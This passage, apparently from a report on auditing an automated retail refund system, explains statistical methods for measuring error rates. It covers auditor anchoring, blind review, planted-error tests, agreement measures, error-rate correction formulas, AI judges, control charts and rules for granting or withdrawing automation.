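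A bigger weakness is that the procedure depends on a declared rate of change, which nobody knows how to measure. Deng tried to estimate a safe value from the earlier part of each main dataset, but the audits were so sparse that the typical upper bounds on past change were about 8 to 16 times the error limit. In a simulation where the true error rate was slightly over the limit, declaring half the real rate of change led to wrongful approval in up to 61 per cent of trials, and declaring no change led to it in nearly all. Declaring one and a half times the real rate almost eliminated wrongful approvals, but the procedure then approved safe automation only 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 29.5 per cent when the declared rate was correct.

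Deng treats the allowance as a policy choice that managers have to defend. This is more honest than leaving it at zero without saying so, as an organisation does when it quotes last quarter's audit as today's error rate. The allowance also gives the refund desk a reason to audit claims within days. At 0.1 points a week, week-old evidence uses up a thirtieth of the desk's 3 per cent limit, while ten-week-old evidence uses up a third.

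## How reliable the auditors are

The refund desk's audit figures are reliable only if the auditors' verdicts are correct. An auditor who passes a wrong refund makes the system look better than it is, and one who objects to a correct refund makes it look worse. How often auditors make these mistakes depends partly on what they see before they decide.

The retailer can audit decisions in three ways. In an unblinded audit, the auditor sees the claim and the system's decision, then marks the decision right or wrong. In a blind audit, the auditor decides the claim without seeing the system's decision, and software compares the two. The auditor can also decide blind, then look at the system's decision and reconsider.

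### Anchoring on the system's answer

People tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this with 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes to quotations from community conversations. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4, and others saw none. Majorities chose 40 per cent of GPT-4's labels when they had not seen them, and 81 to 87 per cent when they had.

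Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels to grade GPT-4. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both wrong labels and missed ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from workers who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from those who had, although its labels were the same both times. Choosing themes is subjective, so the effect may be smaller where auditors apply clear refund rules.

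Expertise only partly protects against anchoring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. An auditor who sees the system's answer is likewise most likely to err on the claims the system got wrong, which the audit is meant to find.

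Anchoring can also inflate an error count. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) studied people who checked whether AI-generated video adverts showed the product correctly. In 58 per cent of scenes, a majority of reviewers who saw an AI judge's warnings on screen marked the product wrong. Two reviewers who later watched the same 60 adverts without the warnings marked an average of 26 per cent. One had taken part in the first round, and that reviewer's figure fell from 57 to 19 per cent. The warnings probably drew attention to real faults, but some of the extra marks may have been mistakes. In a separate test, only 46 per cent of the judge's warnings were right, while reviewers accepted 75 per cent of those they saw.

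### Deciding blind and then reconciling

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested the third design on 46 physicians. Each physician answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent because the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

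The sources made a large difference when the AI was wrong and the physician had been right. Physicians who thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one did kept theirs in 8 of 23. An auditor who reads a convincing explanation from the refund system may abandon a correct verdict in the same way, so the retailer should log the blind verdict before the auditor sees anything else.

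Reconciling disagreements is useful when the auditor has overlooked a document that the system used. But if auditors reconsider only the claims on which they disagreed with the system, the measured error rate can only fall. If they disagree on 14 of 350 claims and then withdraw seven objections, the measured rate halves, but nobody has rechecked the other 336 claims, where the auditor and the system may have made the same mistake. The retailer could send a second auditor the 14 disputed claims mixed with a random sample of the other 336, without revealing which were disputed.

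Deciding before seeing an AI's opinion doesn't always lead to a better final decision. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion before making a diagnosis scored 85 per cent on average, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82 per cent, which is not a statistically significant difference. A hospital that wants good diagnoses might choose either order, but an audit has to measure the AI's errors independently. In the trial, the AI was told to analyse each case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that it relied on the clinician's answer when that was already in its prompt. It is safer to withhold the other answer altogether.

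The evidence is mixed on whether blind review takes longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people took about 50 per cent longer to label texts when they could not see a model's labels. Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions saved no time, and the advert reviewers took a median of 2.9 minutes without warnings and 4.1 with them. If blind review did take 50 per cent longer, the refund desk's weekly audit would take 35 hours instead of 23.

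### When errors are rare

Blind auditors can still miss errors because they seldom see any. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority verdict of seven students slightly increased the share missed. A majority vote reduces errors only if each voter is right more than half the time, and the average student recognised fewer than half of the cancerous cells.

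At the refund desk, only one automated claim in 50 is wrong. Attention can also fade during a session, much as it does among programmers who approve a coding agent's commands. One advert reviewer worked both with and without warnings. Without them, the reviewer marked 25 per cent of scenes in the first 20 adverts and 12 per cent in the last 20, while the median time per advert fell from 4.4 to 1.5 minutes. The reviewer's marks showed no such decline when the warnings were shown.

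Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. The labellers got immediate feedback on a third of the images, and one in five of the other images was cancerous. When one in five of the feedback images was also cancerous, people missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells in the other images. When half the feedback images were cancerous, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

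That trade-off may be a bad one for a refund desk. If more feedback on wrong claims raised the false-alarm rate from 0.2 to 1 per cent, the auditors would wrongly object to about three more claims a week, in a sample with only seven real errors. Changing how people answered worked better in the experiment. Pooled yes-or-no answers missed 28 per cent of cancerous cells under the low-share feedback. When people instead gave probabilities, which the researchers recalibrated using the known images, the pooled estimates missed about 9 per cent and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of normal cells.

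### Testing auditors with planted errors

The retailer can test how reliable its auditors are by mixing claims with known answers into their work. Suppose they catch 60 of 100 planted errors and object to two of 1,000 decisions that careful reviewers have confirmed as correct. Their sensitivity (the share of errors caught) is 60 per cent, and their specificity (the share of correct decisions passed) is 99.8 per cent.

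Auditors' confidence can't replace such a test. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers' confidence hardly varied with their success in finding defects.

Planted errors should cover several types, because some are much harder to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants caught 82 per cent of figures with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors they had to apply the definitions to spot. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Participants rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the correct one after each rejection, so approving and rejecting should take equal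 effort on an audit form.

Errors of omission need particular care because AI auditors tend to miss them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were passages that Litvak had deleted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in AI judges of clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested made the judges usable. It cites a study in which physicians did no worse on omissions than on other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each. The whole problem with the kettle refund was also an omission, the missing shipping record.

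A test with planted errors can make auditors look more reliable than they are. If half the claims in the test batch are wrong, auditors will be more alert than in an ordinary week. Planting five errors a week among 350 real claims would keep errors rare, but collecting 100 results would take 20 weeks. The retailer would also have to remove old dates and other clues that show which claims were planted.

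### Agreement between auditors

Double review, in which two auditors separately decide the same claims, can be used without knowing the correct answers in advance. Two auditors can also catch more errors than one. If each catches 60 per cent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84 per cent. Misses are often related, though, because some errors are hard for any auditor to spot.

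The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two auditors each mark 20 of 1,000 claims wrong, but only ten are the same claims. They agree on 980 claims, or 98 per cent. Yet two people who each marked 2 per cent of claims at random would agree on 96.08 per cent. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

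Here it is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ 0.0392, or 0.49, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers. For the adverts, Agarwaal and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.80 on which scenes to replace and 0.61 on whether the product was right, but only 0.26 on the script and 0.11 on where to put captions. They note that the reviewers may have agreed more because they saw the same AI warnings. In the theme-labelling experiment, all five people endorsed only 8 per cent of GPT-4's labels when working blind, but 38 per cent when the software had already highlighted them. A retailer should therefore calculate kappa only from blind verdicts, and even then a high value can mean that the auditors are making the same mistake.

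### Correcting the error rate

Once the retailer knows its auditors' sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the audit result with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two sources of "wrong" verdicts, which are real errors that the auditors catch and right decisions that they reject:

marked rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

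Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (marked rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If auditors have a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 99.8 per cent, and they mark 1.0 per cent of decisions wrong, the true error rate is about 1.3 per cent (0.008 ÷ 0.598). If 134 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, the auditors catch about 80 of them and wrongly reject about 20 of the other 9,866, so they mark about 100 decisions wrong, or 1.0 per cent.

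The result is sensitive to small changes in specificity, as the table shows for the same marked rate of 1.0 per cent.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 99.8% | 1.3% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 99.0% | 0% |

In the last row, false alarms alone would account for every "wrong" verdict. The planted test cannot show which row applies, because catching 60 errors out of 100 is consistent with a sensitivity from 50 to 70 per cent, and two false alarms in 1,000 are consistent with a specificity as low as 99.3 per cent.

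The correction can change a decision about automation. The refund desk's auditors find seven errors in 350 claims, or 2 per cent. If their sensitivity were 60 per cent and their specificity 99.8 per cent, the estimated true rate would be 3.0 per cent, which reaches the desk's error limit even before allowing for sampling error.

When an auditor rarely notices errors, no formula can make an audit that finds none informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge in a live transaction service that detected only about a fifth of the known types of problem and reported an error rate of zero on one batch. The paper concludes that, without independent human data, a reported rate of zero sets no upper limit on the true rate.

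### AI judges as auditors

AI judges make it affordable to check every decision. One could review the refund desk's 7,000 automated claims overnight. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports tests of an AI judge that evaluated answers to surgical patients' questions. The paper lists scale, speed and consistent use of the criteria as the main advantages, but warns that a judge may favour output from models like itself or repeat the errors of the system it evaluates.

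Shared errors are most likely when the judge and the system are the same model or closely related models. If the refund model misreads a clause about opened packaging, a second copy will probably misread it too and pass the decision. A judge from another developer is a better choice, since Tan and colleagues found that such a model repeated few of the first model's persistent errors. Litvak's result also supports using a mixture of systems, because the pooled systems caught 22 more errors than the best one alone.

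Using an auditor model from a different supplier does not guarantee an independent or complete audit. In the research for *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a reviewer model from a different supplier checked each report, with access to the raw records. One report took 21 rounds of review to pass, and for every report the reviewer still found substantive problems in the next-to-last round.

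AI judges can anchor on earlier decisions, as people do. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a judge corrected 21.6 per cent of wrong labels when it assessed cases afresh, but 11.3 per cent when its prompt included the earlier label and related details. Judges can also anchor on their own verdicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that when an AI assessed several criticisms of one scientific paper in a single conversation, its first judgement carried over to later ones. A refund judge should therefore assess each claim in a new conversation, without seeing the system's decision.

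### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI has used an AI reviewer on code that its own models write. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer checked every pull request inside the company and, by October 2025, more than 100,000 a day from outside. The reviewer can search the whole codebase and run the code. In tests, GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms with this access than when it saw only the proposed change.

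OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore or switch off a reviewer that bothers them too often. A comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment costs $5 and a false alarm costs another $20. A comment about a bug that would cost $200 is worth making if it is at least 12 per cent likely to be right, but a comment that would save $10 has to be at least 84 per cent likely.

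The reviewer commented on 36 per cent of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46 per cent of those comments, compared with 53 per cent of comments on code by people. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on AI-written code, even though Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model. But the rates cannot rule out shared blind spots, because a bug that both overlook produces no comment and so changes neither percentage. A further test gives some reason for concern, because when the reviewer had less computation for reasoning, its detection of known bugs fell faster on code by Codex than on code by people.

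They acknowledge having no clean way to measure this problem, and warn against treating a review without comments as a guarantee. They also saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, but give no figures.

A retrospective audit may call for the opposite setting. Agarwaal and colleagues tuned their product judge to catch nearly every defect, because a reviewer can dismiss a false warning with one click. At a stricter setting, 71 per cent of the judge's warnings would have been correct, but it would have caught only 15 of 29 defective scenes. The retailer cannot use the judge's count as an error rate at either setting. Even the judge that Gan and colleagues certified could rarely approve successes by itself.

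### Combining many AI verdicts with a few human ones

The estimator in the previous section that corrected a judge's predictions with random human audits was a form of prediction-powered inference. It gave the judge full weight. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) presents a version with an adjustable weight, λ:

estimated error rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (AI rate over all cases − AI rate in the sample).

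At the refund desk, the calculation might go as follows.

1. The judge checks all 7,000 automated claims and marks 210 of them wrong, or 3.0 per cent.
2. Auditors check a random 350 without seeing the judge's verdicts. They mark seven wrong, or 2.0 per cent.
3. The judge marked 12 of those same 350 claims wrong, or 3.43 per cent. Five of the 12 are among the auditors' seven.
4. By chance, then, the sample contains slightly too many claims that look bad to the judge. The difference is 3.0 − 3.43, or −0.43 percentage points.
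5. The best weight is the share of errors among claims the judge marked wrong (5 of 12) minus the share among claims it passed (2 of 338), which is 0.41.
6. The estimate is 2.0 + 0.41 × (−0.43), or about 1.8 per cent.

The standard error falls from 0.73 to 0.62 percentage points, as if the auditors had checked about 480 claims instead of 350. With a weight of 1, it would be 0.83 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so including it does little harm to the estimate.

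The Rogan–Gladen formula can also correct a judge's verdicts, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that it becomes unstable when the judge is weak. However, the formula lets the retailer reuse the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity after changing the refund model, provided they stay the same on the new model's decisions. Prediction-powered inference needs fresh human verdicts each time, which makes it safer when the judge's sensitivity or specificity may have changed. It corrects only the judge's mistakes, so any errors that the human auditors miss remain in the estimate. If the auditors see the judge's verdicts first, anchoring will also make the judge look more accurate than it is.

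### Cases with no agreed answer

Some claims have no answer that careful auditors would agree on. Suppose a customer returns a jacket because it smells of smoke, and the policy covers goods that are "not as described". One auditor would pay and another would refuse, and neither would be mistaken. The earlier definition of a wrong decision relies on a careful reviewer's judgement, so it can't be used to tell whether either decision is wrong.

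Experts can disagree widely. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees independently judged 882 papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An audit that used either committee as the standard would have counted every disagreement as the other's mistake, without showing that either had chosen badly.

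Repeated disagreement on one kind of case may mean that the policy is unclear. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* examined 126 errors by people and AI tools that vetted buyers of synthetic DNA. In about 40 per cent of the errors, the screener departed from the written criteria, and most of these departures followed a few patterns. For example, screeners failed to flag personal email addresses when the buyer was an otherwise reputable researcher in China. Carelessness could explain such a pattern, but the rule may also be hard to apply or a poor fit for those buyers.

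A majority vote would settle the jacket claim but hide the dispute. The retailer can instead record such claims as disputed and report the error rate as a range. If auditors find seven clear errors and ten disputed decisions among 350, the rate in the sample is between 2.0 and 4.9 per cent, depending on how many of the ten the retailer counts as errors.

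## How audit findings improve the system

An audit reduces errors only if the retailer changes the system in response. In three weeks, the refund desk's auditors check 1,050 automated claims and find 21 errors. If the retailer corrected only those 21 claims, the causes would remain and the system would keep making about 140 errors a week.

### One cycle at the refund desk

The staff first use the log to trace each error to its cause. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this step for a system that decides appeals over damaged parcels at a large Chinese delivery company. They classify each error by whether the system had no rule for the case, a wrong rule or conflicting rules, and then look for shared root causes. In one round, six errors had two causes, and two rule changes corrected four of the six. Fixing shared causes takes fewer changes than fixing each error separately,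 which matters because any change may break a decision that the system used to get right.

Suppose the refund desk's 21 errors sort as follows.

| Cause | Errors found | Estimated errors a week | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse had already sent a replacement | 9 | 60 | Data: look up the shipping record |
| Forged photograph | 5 | 33 | Eligibility: send claims that rest on a photograph to staff |
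| Misread clause on opened packaging | 4 | 27 | Prompt: restate the clause with examples |
| No common cause | 3 | 20 | None yet |

The estimates are rough. Nine errors are consistent with a weekly total anywhere from 27 to 114.

Better data helps when the system lacked a fact. A fixed rule helps when people can state the right answer exactly, such as never refunding more than the customer paid. A new prompt may be enough when the model misreads a policy. Raising the threshold works only if wrong decisions score lower than right ones. The kettle claim scored 0.94, so a threshold of 0.95 would have sent it to a person, along with about 1,400 other claims a week. Narrowing the range of decisions eligible for automation is the least precise remedy, but it is sensible while nobody knows how to recognise the errors. Retraining can correct many small patterns of error at once, but it may also change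 decisions unrelated to the audit, so it needs the most testing.

The retailer then runs the changed system on the 1,050 audited claims. Suppose the first attempt refuses every refund if a replacement has gone out. It corrects all nine errors but also refuses two customers whose replacements arrived broken too, although the old system had rightly paid them. The staff change it to send such claims to a person and run the test again. Skipping this step can make a system less accurate. When a specialist at the delivery company replaced the system's 62 rules with a simple decision tree without the usual tests, accuracy fell to 66.8 per cent, lower than models achieved with no rules at all.

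Good results on stored cases don't guarantee an improvement for live customers. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) examined 183 changes from an archive of experiments by the media site Upworthy. Pre-release test scores were only weakly related to the live results, and Schultzberg's release rule would have sent all 183 changes to a live experiment.

The retailer therefore releases the change to 5 per cent of automated claims, about 350 a week, and audits all of them. These audits would quickly expose a version that gets a tenth of its claims wrong, but they can't prove that the change helps. If the fix removes the 60 weekly errors about replacements, the error rate falls from 2 to 1.1 per cent, or from seven errors in 350 claims to about four. Chance alone could produce that difference. The retailer would need to audit about 3,300 claims from each version to have an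 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Auditing only the claims where a replacement had gone out is quicker, since the whole improvement should appear there.

These steps follow the plan–do–study–act cycle of industrial quality control, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming popularised. A team plans a change and predicts its effect, tries it on a small scale, compares the result with the prediction, and then adopts, amends or drops the change. The prediction has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "errors about replacements will fall from 60 a week to almost none" rather than "the system will improve".

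Some changes need more scrutiny than others. AWS's *Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends automated tests alone for minor prompt edits, and a colleague's review as well for a new tool. For a new model or more autonomy, it adds approval from a technical lead and a business owner. If quality drops after a release, the software should return to the previous version automatically, and the team should test that procedure every quarter. AWS limits automated tests alone to edits that cannot materially change the agent's behaviour, but that is hard to predict. Even rewording how a prompt asks the model for its confidence can move claims across the threshold.

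### Fast and slow loops

A full cycle takes weeks, which is too long if the desk is losing money to forged photographs, so it helps to run two loops. In the fast loop, staff take over the affected kind of claim within hours of an alarm, before anyone knows the cause. In the slow loop, they find the cause, change or retrain the system and, if the evidence supports it, let the system do more alone. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other possible responses to an alarm, including recalibration and the suspension of a single feature.

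If 1,000 automated claims a week depend on a photograph, pausing their automation adds 67 hours of staff review a week. The retailer therefore needs an alarm that goes off soon after errors increase, but rarely when nothing has changed.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains how hospitals can use control charts for this purpose. A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits that mark its normal range. A point outside the limits suggests that something specific has changed. The refund desk can plot the errors it finds each week. With 350 audits a week and a true error rate of 2 per cent, it would find seven errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(350 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 2.6. A common upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, which is 14.9 here, so 15 or more errors in a week would exceed it.

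The chart judges each week separately. Five weeks in a row with 12 errors would never reach the limit, although they add up to 60 errors where 35 would be normal. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) carries the evidence forward. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives a version for outcomes with two possible values. If θ₀ is the normal error rate and θ₁ is the rate to detect, then

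- each wrong decision adds log(θ₁ ÷ θ₀);
- each right decision adds log((1 − θ₁) ÷ (1 − θ₀)), which is negative.

The sum never goes below zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a chosen limit.

A CUSUM designed to detect a rise in the error rate from 2 to 4 per cent adds 0.693 for each error and subtracts 0.0206 for each right decision. In a normal week, seven errors add 4.9 and 343 right decisions subtract 7.1, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At 4 per cent, 14 errors add 9.7 and 336 right decisions subtract 6.9, so the sum grows by about 2.8 a week. The table gives the approximate average time to an alarm with a CUSUM limit of 6.

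| True error rate | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (false alarms) | 4 years | 4 years |
| 3% | 9 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 4% | 2.3 weeks | 1.9 weeks |

For the same number of false alarms, the CUSUM detects an increase faster, especially when the increase is small. With a limit of 4, it would detect a doubling in a little over a week but give nearly two false alarms a year. The time between false alarms also depends on the sampling frequency. A textbook setting in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 465 samples between false alarms, which is nearly nine years at one sample a week but less than three weeks at one an hour.

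Any such alarm comes late because errors have to accumulate first. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this on a question-answering model by adding harder questions from step 200. The error rate rose above the permitted level at step 280. An alarm that relied on human labels went off at around step 530, and one that also used another model's verdicts went off at around step 500. Organisations therefore watch cruder signals too. *State of the AI* describes a radiology team that checks its software daily for technical failures and weekly for changes in usage and data.

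After an alarm, staff also have to find out whether the system changed or the auditing did. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three commercial products that write medical notes. An AI judge reviewed suspected errors, and changing only its instructions raised the share it confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. The paper suggests having the judge score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. If its verdicts on those cases differ from before, the judge has changed.

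### Granting and withdrawing autonomy

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* proposes rules for how much an agent may do alone. A new agent may only read information, however well it did in tests. It can then rise through three more levels. At the highest, it has full access and people review its actions only afterwards. The agent's score, out of 100, covers its last 50 actions. To enter a level, it must keep its score at least five points above the level's lower limit for that whole period. It loses the level as soon as its score falls below the limit. For example, the highest level starts at 91, so an agent needs 96 to enter it but stays there unless its score drops below 91. This gap stops an agent near the boundary from switching back and forth between levels.

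Withdrawal should be quicker than promotion because it needs less evidence. The refund desk needs at least 99 clean audits to show that a type of claim meets its 3 per cent limit. But three errors in the first ten audits would justify stopping, since a system within the limit would do that badly only about three times in a thousand. The retailer can also reverse a mistaken withdrawal the next day, having lost only $4 a claim in staff time, whereas a mistaken promotion makes it pay out money it may never recover.

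Fifty actions are too few to justify the highest level. A run of 50 without an error is still consistent with an error rate of 5.8 per cent, and the refund desk makes 50 automated decisions in 72 minutes. Meta's requirement of 60 days without an incident is a better model, because it gives problems that develop slowly time to appear. AWS offers its numbers as a starting template and reports no results from using them.

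Withdrawing automation quickly works only if staff can take over the work. Sending the whole automated tier back to them would more than triple the hours they spend on reviews. Claims would wait, or reviewers would rush them. The retailer should therefore be able to withdraw automation from one category at a time.

Audits of an old model version may not apply to a new one, because it is a different system. The retailer can keep some of the old audit evidence by running both versions on a week's claims while only the old one acts. Suppose the two versions disagree on 210 of the 7,000 automated claims. Past audits still apply where they agree, so auditors can concentrate on the 210, which take 14 hours to review. The new version will also give different confidence scores. If it would automate 500 claims that the old version sent to staff, no audit covers those, and staff should keep deciding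 them until they can compare their decisions with the new version's.

### Selective labels

Retraining needs claims with known answers, and the easiest source is the review queue. Staff decide 3,000 claims a week there, which gives the retailer 12,000 labelled examples in four weeks. None of these is a confident error like the kettle refund, because the system acts on claims it is confident about without sending them to the queue. Retraining on the queue alone may therefore improve the system's decisions on difficult-looking claims, but it provides no information about the system's confident errors.

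The selective labels problem arises when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) links the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues and illustrates it with bail. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can find out whether that person would have returned to court. In a toy example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one kind of case, and every accepted case has a positive outcome. Retraining on those cases therefore pushes the model's single parameter to the highest value allowed.

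A system can also lack feedback on cases below its confidence threshold. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a code editor that shows a suggestion only when its model is confident enough, and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. The editor therefore gets feedback on the suggestions it shows but none on those it withholds.

Random audits correct the refund desk's data by adding 350 labelled claims a week from the automated tier, including about seven confident errors, or 364 a year. In training, each audited claim should count 20 times as much as a claim from the queue, as it does in the retailer's error-rate estimate, so that the two groups together represent the whole week. Schultzberg makes a similar case for software that releases changes on test scores alone. Nobody then measures how those changes affect live users, so a decline goes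 unnoticed unless a random share of the changes still goes through a live experiment.

Audited labels are still opinions, and a model can learn reviewers' habits as if they were the truth. Suppose most of the staff refuse claims for smoky jackets because a senior colleague always has. The system learns to refuse them too, and its confidence grows until those claims enter the automated tier. The auditors share the habit, so they mark the refusals as correct. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines a more serious example, in which doctors withdraw life support from a patient after a cardiac arrest, so nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. Researchers often assume the doctors were right. A model trained on that assumption can copy the doctors' mistakes and make its predictions come true.

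Past mistakes can lead to new ones without retraining. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave models past decisions on similar requests alongside the written policy. In four of seven models, new decisions shifted towards the recorded ones, and incorrect records led a DeepSeek model to wrong decisions. Neither of two instructions removed the effect in that model. The size of the effect also varied between models in the same family, so the paper recommends testing for it again after every change of model.

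The best protection is a label that does not depend on a reviewer's opinion, such as the result of the warehouse's inspection of returned goods. Where no such label exists, the retailer can train the system on verdicts from reviewers who had not seen its decision, and leave out disputed claims.

### Training on certified decisions

Human labels are expensive, so a retailer may want to train the system on its own confident decisions, treating them as correct. Gan and colleagues tested this approach, with a safeguard, on their judges of AI agents' work. They first used tasks that people had labelled to certify a threshold for automatic rejection, with an error limit of 10 per cent. They then ran the judge on a pool of unlabelled records and used every record below the threshold as a training example of a failure. If the certificate holds, at most 10 per cent of these labels are wrong.

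| Records | Round | Labels taken from the pool | Wrong labels | Share certified before | Share certified after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live websites (pilot) | 1 | 437 of 914 | 4.1% | 57.5% | 58.5% |
| Live websites | 1 | 262 of 914 | 0.8% | 57.5% | 58.5% |
| Live websites | 2 | 336 of 914 | 2.4% | 58.5% | 46.5% |
| Customer service | 1 | 296 of 2,200 | 0.0% | 29.3% | 34.3% |
| Customer service | 2 | 338 of 2,200 | 0.3% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
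| Simple web tasks | 1 | 837 of 1,296 | 0.2% | 83.0% | 82.0% |

Between 0 and 4.1 per cent of the labels in each of the six harvests were wrong, well within the limit. When a judge trained on other kinds of work could not certify a threshold for the customer-service dialogues, the procedure took no labels.

In the second round on live websites, only 2.4 per cent of the labels were wrong, yet the share of work that the judge could take over fell by 12 percentage points. The certificate limits how many labels are wrong but not how unrepresentative they are. All of them were failures that the judge could already spot easily, and a second pass over a small pool increased this bias. On the human-labelled calibration tasks, however, the certified share rose from 38.9 to 48.6 per cent in the second round, so a team that relied on those tasks would have kept the worse judge. Gan and colleagues recommend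 a single round unless the pool is large and the judge has already trained on that kind of work. Each result comes from one training run.

The refund desk's 7,000 automated decisions include 140 wrong ones. If the system were trained on all 7,000, the wrong labels would do more harm than their 2% share suggests, because about 60 of them would again teach it to refund customers who already had a replacement. Self-training can extend what a system does well, but it cannot reveal the errors that the system makes with confidence.

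### Loops in production

Few organisations have published before-and-after figures for this kind of loop. In addition to the figures from Zha and colleagues, *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for software that suggests replies to Airbnb's support staff, and *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) gives them for an assistant that answers questions from NVIDIA's employees. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) covers the software company Cursor's coding agent, and Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* covers an assistant for online merchants. OpenAI (2026) writes in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that it uses its coding agent's logs to see where the rollout needs tuning, but gives no figures for the effect.

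| System | Source of feedback | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery company, damage appeals | Staff who review every case | 77.0% to 77.3% of decisions right, on cases set aside |
| Airbnb, suggested replies | Staff who handle every case | Correctness score from 0.851 to 0.882 |
| NVIDIA, employee assistant | Users' "thumbs down" ratings | 73.8% to 77.5% of queries rephrased correctly |
| Cursor, coding agent | Users' behaviour | Edits that stay in the code up 2.28% |
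| Shopify, merchant assistant | AI judges and automatic checks | About 93% to 99% on checks of syntax |

The delivery company's results show how much the choice of test cases matters. On the cases that guided the changes, the system was right 79.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.7 per cent for the language model it replaced. On 1,462 cases set aside beforehand, 22 days of changes raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Approving every appeal would have been right in 76.6 per cent of those cases, and the system caught only 29 per cent of the appeals that staff refused. Staff saw the system's recommendation before deciding, so anchoring may have inflated all these figures.

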